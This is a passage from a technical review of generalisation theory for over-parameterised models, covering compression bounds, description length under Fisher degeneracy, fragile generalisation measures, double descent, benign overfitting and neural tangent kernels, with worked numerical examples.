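A shorter code reduces that term too. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a student model by the choices made during its training instead of by its weights. A teacher model trains on real text. At each step, the student generates numbered batches of text from its current distribution, using a random-number generator with a known seed. The encoder picks one batch so that the chosen text is distributed like the teacher's, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the seed and the list of chosen batch numbers can rebuild the student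 exactly. Each batch number takes about as many bits as the divergence from the teacher to the student, so a step adds few bits when their distributions are close.

At 20 tokens per weight, the code takes about 1 bit per weight, and fewer for larger models. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from 4 bits to 1 lowers the term C log V from about 1.5 nats to about 0.4. For models with a billion weights, Qiu and colleagues report better bounds than 4-bit quantisation would give even if rounding caused no loss. They also find that larger models have shorter codes for a given loss. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass, then rose as the model began to memorise.

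This bound applies only to the student, although the teacher has a similar loss. The code length depends on how the student learned, not on the shape of the loss around its final weights, so a short code shows that the learned function is simple but not that the solution is degenerate.

For later stages of training, the prior can be based on the pre-trained model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change from the pre-trained weights, which is enough to bound performance on the new task. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies choosing a prompt while the weights stay fixed. Under a uniform prior, a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a complexity term of 216 nats, which limits the generalisation gap to about 0.33 with 1,000 examples but gives a vacuous bound with 100. The paper therefore uses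 more informative priors.

### Description length and degeneracy

The principle of minimum description length prefers the model that gives the shortest total code for the data. For a regular model with Jeffreys' prior, the classical approximation to this length is

nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √(det I(w)) dw

and so description length is not free of Fisher information. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, point out that the formula does not carry over to networks. The second term penalises every weight, and the determinant in the third is zero wherever the matrix is degenerate. In the two-weight model it is zero everywhere, so the third term is minus infinity.

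They replace d with a local dimension, the number of significant dimensions of the Fisher matrix at a given w. In their formula, the remaining directions can contribute a "negative complexity", so adding weights can make a model simpler. This agrees with the fact that redundant weights need not lengthen a code. But like other counts of eigenvalues, the local dimension depends on a cut-off and misses directions of fourth order.

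Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use volume instead. A sender and a receiver share the network architecture and agree on a finite list of distributions, such that every distribution in the model is within a divergence of about 1/n of one on the list. The sender first names the entry closest to the best fit and then encodes the data with it. The code for an entry has length log(1/v), where v is the share of parameter space that gives nearly the same distribution. Entries that many weight settings can represent therefore get short codes. By the volume law, the total exceeds the ideal code length by

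λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a bounded remainder. The theorem assumes independent examples, a realisable truth and probabilities that stay above some positive minimum.

The link to practical compression is looser. Urdshals and colleagues compare the volume of one rounding cell with the volume of the region where the loss rises by at most ε, and conclude that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. But a cell can have a small enough volume and still be too wide in the steep directions. For K = w₁², with a second weight w₂ that has no effect, λ is ½ and the formula gives 5 bits per weight at ε = 10⁻⁶. A grid with the same spacing for both weights needs about 10 bits per weight, because its spacing must be fine enough for w₁. Only a code that uses no bits for w₂ would match the predicted total of 10 bits.

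They rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to a uniform grid and found the smallest number of grid values that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5 nats. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98. The fits exclude the checkpoints that did not follow the line.

The correlation has two other possible explanations. Both quantities rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. Both may also reflect ordinary curvature. To second order, rounding raises the average loss in proportion to the trace of the Hessian, and the LLC estimates for the components of Pythia-1B almost exactly followed the trace of the Fisher matrix. Urdshals and colleagues name the sensitivity of the estimates to their settings as a main limitation.

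### Are the measures robust?

Some researchers use the quantities in these bounds to compare trained networks, even when the bounds are vacuous. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* that many such measures change drastically when the network's performance hardly changes.

Their main example is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. It does not change when one rescales a ReLU unit, so it avoids the simplest objection to measures based on weight size. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on pictures of clothing, with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images:

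- With SGD and momentum, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew.
- With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was close to 0.1 and did not move in a consistent direction.
- With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it began near 100,000 or higher and fell by a factor of 10,000.

The test error was similar in all three cases. In another experiment, after the network had fitted every training example, the path norm rose with Adam and slowly fell with SGD.

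A standard PAC-Bayes measure was more stable under changes of optimiser, but it gave almost the same values for the MNIST, clothing and CIFAR-10 datasets, even though their error rates differ widely. The number of parameters had the best stability score of all because it never changes during training, so stability alone is clearly not enough.

Zhang and Louis also examined the tightest compression bounds for image classifiers, which Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022. As the training set grew, the term for the network's complexity stayed almost constant. The compressed network's training error was large and rose until it nearly matched its test error. The bound was tight mainly because the compressed network fitted its training data badly. The original network would have fitted the same data almost perfectly, so the bound, though valid for the compressed network, does not explain why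 the original generalises.

One measure, based on the probability P that random weights fit the whole training set, did follow the difficulty of the data. Restricting the prior to weights that fit gives a PAC-Bayes divergence of log(1/P), which is the counterpart of the free energy for a loss that only counts mistakes. The resulting bound ranked the three data sets correctly and fell with n at about the right rate. This is further evidence that the volume of weights that fit the data matters, but it is not evidence that singularities produce that volume.

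One of the three objections the paper answers is that a good measure should react to the optimiser, because the optimiser influences which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis agree, and object only to large changes in the measure when the predictions or test error stay the same. They show that such changes can occur in networks with normalisation layers, where a suitable schedule of rising learning rates makes the weights grow without changing any prediction at any point in training.

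A second objection is that newer measures already correct for the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested several corrected measures and still found reversed trends. LLC estimates could be tested the same way, since in practice they depend on how the weights are scaled, even though the exact coefficient does not.

The third objection concerns the measure based on P. Nobody can calculate P for a large network, so researchers approximate the network by a Gaussian process, its limit at infinite width. This approximation removes any effect of the optimiser and the ability of finite networks to learn new features from data. The measure's stability may therefore come partly from leaving out things that matter. Zhang and Louis accept this and treat the measure as a standard for comparison, not as a full explanation.

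## Can a model with more parameters than data generalise without degeneracy?

A model with more parameters than data points can generalise without degeneracy if the data are suitable. Linear regression with independent inputs has an invertible Fisher information matrix however many inputs there are, so degeneracy can't explain its behaviour when parameters outnumber data points. Yet it reproduces several behaviours that researchers often treat as unique to neural networks, including predicting accurately after fitting noisy data exactly.

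### Too little rank or too little data

Let y = w_0·x plus normal noise of variance σ², where x is a vector of d independent standard normal inputs. Take σ = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 100 training examples. The model is regular, and its population Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. Only the sample Fisher matrix I_n = XᵀX/n has them, where the rows of X are the 100 input vectors.

Classical theory and singular learning theory both fail here, because both keep d fixed while n grows. With λ = d/2 = 500, they give a generalisation error of 5 nats, which corresponds to a mean squared prediction error of 10. Predicting zero for every input has an error of only ‖w_0‖², the squared length of the true weights, which is 1 in the examples below.

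A model can therefore leave the classical theory through missing rank, through a high ratio d/n, or through both.

| | d far below n | d above n |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher matrix invertible | Classical theory works | The ratio causes the failure, as in the regression above |
| Fisher matrix degenerate | The missing rank causes the failure, as in the two-weight model with 1,000 examples | Both can cause it, as in many image classifiers |

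### The minimum-norm fit

When d is above n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. The usual choice is the shortest one:

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This formula inverts an n-by-n matrix instead of the d-by-d matrix XᵀX, which has no inverse. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that gradient descent also converges to this solution from a suitable starting point. If the weights start at zero, every gradient is a combination of the n input vectors, so the weights stay in the span of those vectors, which contains only one exact fit.

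Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact average error for normal inputs. The part caused by noise is

σ²d/(n − d − 1) when d ≤ n − 2

σ²n/(d − n − 1) when d ≥ n + 2

and it is infinite for the three values of d in between. Above the threshold there is also a bias:

(1 − n/d)‖w_0‖²

The bias arises because the fit recovers only the part of w_0 that lies in the span of the inputs. The span is a random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so that part has n/d of the squared length of w_0 on average. The noise moves the weights within the span, at right angles to the missing part, so the two errors add.

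The noise term depends on how far the weights must move to fit the noise in one example without changing the fit to the others. They must move at right angles to the other n − 1 input vectors, which leaves d − n + 1 dimensions. The squared length of the example's input vector within those dimensions has a chi-square distribution with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and the smaller it is, the further the weights must move. The average reciprocal of this squared length is 1/(d − n − 1), and adding up the n examples gives the formula. At d = n only one dimension is free, and the input vector may have almost no component along it, so fitting a little noise can require enormous weights. At d = 1,000, 901 dimensions are free, so a small movement is enough.

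The table gives the errors for n = 100 and σ = ‖w_0‖ = 1.

| d | Classical formula, d/n | Noise error | Bias | Smallest positive eigenvalue of I_n (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 4.7 |

The classical formula is too low by a factor of two at d = 50 and by a factor of 11 at d = 90, even though the sample matrix is invertible in both cases.

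The last column shows the source of the noise error, which on both sides of the threshold equals σ²/n times the sum of 1/μ over the positive eigenvalues μ of I_n. Zero eigenvalues add nothing because the minimum-norm fit has no component in those directions. Tiny positive eigenvalues make the error large, and they arise by chance near d = n even though every population eigenvalue is 1. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for gradient descent on least squares, where the smallest positive eigenvalue controls the excess error and falls, then rises, as the number of features grows. The paper conjectures that the features in a network's intermediate layers play the same role, but warns that this eigenvalue may not follow the size of the model in that setting.

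### Double descent

As the number of parameters grows, test error often falls, rises to a peak where the model first fits its training data exactly, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. In the table, the error is still high after the second fall. At d = 1,000 the total error is 1.01, slightly worse than predicting zero, because error from bias has replaced error from noise.

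The second fall in error is more useful when the extra inputs carry information the smaller model lacked. In an example by Belkin and colleagues, y depends on 100 variables, with ‖w_0‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The analyst has 40 examples and uses a random selection of the variables, so those left out act as additional noise. By their formula, the mean squared error on new examples is 1.04 with no variables, 1.72 with 20, about 26 with 38, and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model is therefore the best, and the classical advice to keep the number of variables well below n would have led to a worse choice.

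That advice is right again if the analyst knows which variables matter. If the squared weights fall off as 1/j² and the analyst adds variables from the largest weight to the smallest, the best model has 14 variables and an error of 0.12, compared with 0.67 for the full model. Analysts in machine learning usually lack this knowledge, and a large model with a minimum-norm fit is a good substitute for it.

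In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) find the same curve for correlated inputs and for inputs passed through one random network layer. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends a second, noise-free example from Belkin and colleagues to noisy data.

The peak depends on the fitting method as much as on the model. Hastie and colleagues show that it disappears with the best amount of ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of the weights. In the regression above with d = n = 100, the best penalty lowers the error from infinity to about 0.62. In the kernel models of *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, the peaks come from fitting noisy labels and vanish without noise.

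*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the threshold geometrically. Below it, no weights reach zero training error. Such weights first appear at the threshold, and beyond it they form a high-dimensional surface, which in linear regression has dimension d − n. The training loss is flat along this surface for lack of data, while the population loss L(w) still curves upwards in every direction. According to the review, the rigorous results cover linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but there is still no complete theory.

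### When fitting the noise is harmless

With equal variances in all directions, the regression either suffers from noise or loses the signal. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, ask which other input covariances let the minimum-norm fit pass through every noisy answer and still predict almost as well as the true weights. They order the eigenvalues of the covariance as μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … and define two effective ranks for the directions after the k-th:

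r_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i)/μ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i)²/(Σ_{i>k} μ_i²)

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks simply count them. If a few dominate, both are small. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The noise error then lies, up to constant factors, at

σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

The fit estimates the first k\* directions much as ordinary regression would, which adds a k\*/n term to the error. The noise spreads over the remaining directions, and the more of them there are, the less it affects new predictions. If k\* is not small compared with n, the error stays above a fixed fraction of σ². The signal also requires r_0, the sum of all eigenvalues divided by the largest, to be small compared with n.

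Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, with ten inputs of variance 1 that determine the answer and 100,000 irrelevant inputs of variance 0.0001. The large eigenvalues add up to 10, and so do the small ones, so r_0 = 20, which is well below n. With k\* = 10, both terms of the noise error are 0.01, for a total of about 0.02σ². The classical formula d/n gives 100σ².

The weak inputs of each training example form a vector of squared length about 10 that is nearly orthogonal to those of all other examples. The weights can therefore fit each example's noise by moving a little along its own vector, and a new example has almost no component in that direction. The weak inputs also act as a ridge penalty of about 10 on the weights of the ten strong inputs. The curvature for those weights is about 1,000, so the penalty shrinks the true signal by only 1%.

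Harmless interpolation needs many small but positive eigenvalues. If the degeneracy were exact, so that the weak inputs had zero variance, the model could not use them to fit the noise, and the noise error would be the 0.01σ² of a regression on ten inputs.

Two kinds of spectrum satisfy the conditions. If the input dimension is infinite and the covariance is fixed, the eigenvalues must fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Among spectra of the form k^(−α)(log k)^(−β), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 qualify. With β = 2, the noise error shrinks only like 1/log n, which is 0.07 for a million examples. Many more spectra qualify in finite dimensions. The leading eigenvalues can fall exponentially if there is also a floor of small, equal eigenvalues, as in the example above. The floor must extend over many more than n directions, and the sum of its eigenvalues must be small compared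 with n, though not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard high but finite dimension as the typical setting for harmless interpolation.

### Wide networks as kernel regression

The gradients of a layered network depend on its weights, so the network is not a linear regression. Very wide networks come close to one, however. Let w_s be the random starting weights, and replace the network by its first-order expansion:

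f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w_s) + ∇f(x, w_s)·(w − w_s)

This is linear regression with the entries of the gradient as inputs. Its predictions depend on the gradients only through the neural tangent kernel,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x, w_s)·∇f(x′, w_s)

and small-step gradient descent on squared error ends at kernel regression with Θ, which is the minimum-norm fit in these inputs. For one output and unit noise, the n-by-n matrix of kernel values has the same positive eigenvalues as n·I_n(w_s). The theory inverts this smaller matrix, so zero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix do not get in its way.

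Simon and colleagues explain why width makes the expansion accurate. When the initial weights scale as one over the square root of the width, as is usual, each weight hardly moves during training, but the small movements add up to a large change in the output. The resulting theory shows how the architecture determines which functions are easy to learn, predicts the test error for a given target, and reproduces double descent. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* shows that the test error can also have several peaks. Symmetric inputs give groups of functions with equal kernel eigenvalues, and a peak can appear whenever the number of examples reaches the size of the next group.

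The results on harmless interpolation do not apply directly to neural networks, because the proof by Bartlett and colleagues treats the inputs as linear mixtures of independent variables, and a network's gradients are not such mixtures. Bartlett and colleagues do note that the tangent kernel can have the slowly falling eigenvalues that their result requires, while smooth kernels such as the Gaussian do not.

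The theory also leaves out feature learning, in which hidden units change what they respond to. According to Simon and colleagues, it therefore often overestimates how many examples a network needs. In the two-weight model, whose kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, the expansion holds when training barely changes a² + b². If the true slope is 1 and training starts at (a, b) = (10, 0), b only has to reach about 0.1, and a² + b² goes from 100 to 100.02. If training starts at (0.1, 0.1), the weights end at (1, 1) and a² + b² grows a hundredfold, so the starting kernel predicts the course of training poorly.

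Theorists have found another infinite-width limit in which features do change. It divides the last layer by the width instead of the square root of the width, so the weights must move further. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, in which 200 ReLU units learn a target made of three units with two inputs. With a large output multiplier, the weights barely moved, although the loss fell. With a small multiplier, the units turned until they clustered around the three target directions.

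This clustering brings degeneracy back. The network has 600 weights, and with 200 distinct random directions its Fisher matrix has rank 400. If the units lined up exactly with the three target directions, the rank would be 6. This drop in rank cannot happen in linear regression, because its Fisher matrix is the same at every w.

### Soft preferences for simple functions

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of these behaviours requires a new theory of generalisation. An arbitrarily flexible model can generalise if it prefers simple functions among those that fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on what the model can represent.

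Wilson's main example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient. It fits simple data with its low-order terms, uses the higher ones only when the fit requires them, and can fit pure noise exactly. In another experiment, a penalised polynomial of order 15 matched or beat both an unpenalised one and a quadratic for every sample size and target. These polynomials are regular models. Wilson also fits a Gaussian process, a standard kernel model, to image data with partly random labels. Like the networks in the original experiment, it fits the labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds turn the preference for simple functions into generalisation guarantees.

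Part of Wilson's account of double descent does not hold in general. It relies on a fall in effective dimensionality (MacKay's count applied to the Hessian with a fixed damping α) as the model grows beyond the threshold. Wilson shows such a fall for an image classifier and a linear model. But in linear regression, each added input adds a positive semidefinite term to XXᵀ and so cannot lower any of its eigenvalues. Effective dimensionality can therefore fall only if the inputs or α are rescaled as the model grows. In the regression with normal inputs, it rises towards n while the noise error drops.

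Nobody writes an order-dependent penalty into a neural network, so its preference for simple functions must come from elsewhere. Wilson suggests that flat, simple solutions take up most of the volume of weights that fit the data, and cites experiments in which networks generalised competitively even when their weights were drawn at random until the loss was low. Wilson considers it an open question why larger models have a stronger preference for simplicity. Simon and colleagues accept that implicit preferences are an important part of the answer, but say that explaining how they arise requires a close study of training. They expect a theory closer to physics, built from solvable models, limits and empirical laws, and describe singular learning theory as seeking the same goal with different tools.

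### What is left for degeneracy to explain

In layered networks, simple functions often have many more weight settings than complicated ones. The low learning coefficients of tanh and linear networks on simple targets show this. The extra volume in weight space would give a network a soft preference for simple functions without any penalty term, whether that volume comes from exact singularities or small positive eigenvalues. Training may strengthen this preference. Simon and colleagues report that deep linear networks learn the largest components of a target first, and that small starting weights, depth and minibatch noise all favour low-rank solutions, which are more degenerate.

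The ratio d/n also matters less for some of the largest models. If we treat tokens as independent examples, a language model trained on 20 tokens per weight has d/n = 0.05, which is far from the threshold. The model still has redundant directions, and training it on more tokens does not remove them.

Some flat directions in a network's training loss do change the function it computes. Separately trained networks are often connected by curves of nearly constant training loss, and Wilson stresses that the networks along such a curve make different predictions on new data. The training loss is flat there because these different functions fit the training examples about equally well, as in linear regression with more parameters than examples.

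Aoyagi makes a stronger claim for the learning coefficient, writing that its values for deep linear networks explain double descent. Her description of double descent, as training and generalisation error falling together, covers only part of the curve. The values do help with the far end of it, since λ stops growing once a linear network is wide enough and can fall as layers are added. They do not produce a peak:

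- In the two-layer example with a rank-1 target, λ only rises as the hidden layer widens, and then stays level.
- λ does not depend on n, whereas the peak moves when the number of examples changes.
- λ is the same for any prior that is positive at the true parameters, whereas a suitable ridge penalty, which is equivalent to a normal prior, removes the peak.
- Ordinary linear regression has the peak and no degeneracy.

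A two-layer linear network with 90 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output shows how the two accounts fit together. It has 9,100 weights but can compute only linear functions of 90 inputs, so its learning coefficient λ is 45 when the target is nonzero. With 1,000 examples and unit noise, its least-squares error is 0.099, close to the predicted 2λ/n = 0.09. With 100 examples the error is 10, while 2λ/n is 0.9. Only the ratio of parameters to examples explains this rise, provided the parameter count is taken to be 90, the rank of the Fisher matrix at every true parameter. Using all 9,100 weights would place the network far above the threshold, when it is just below it.
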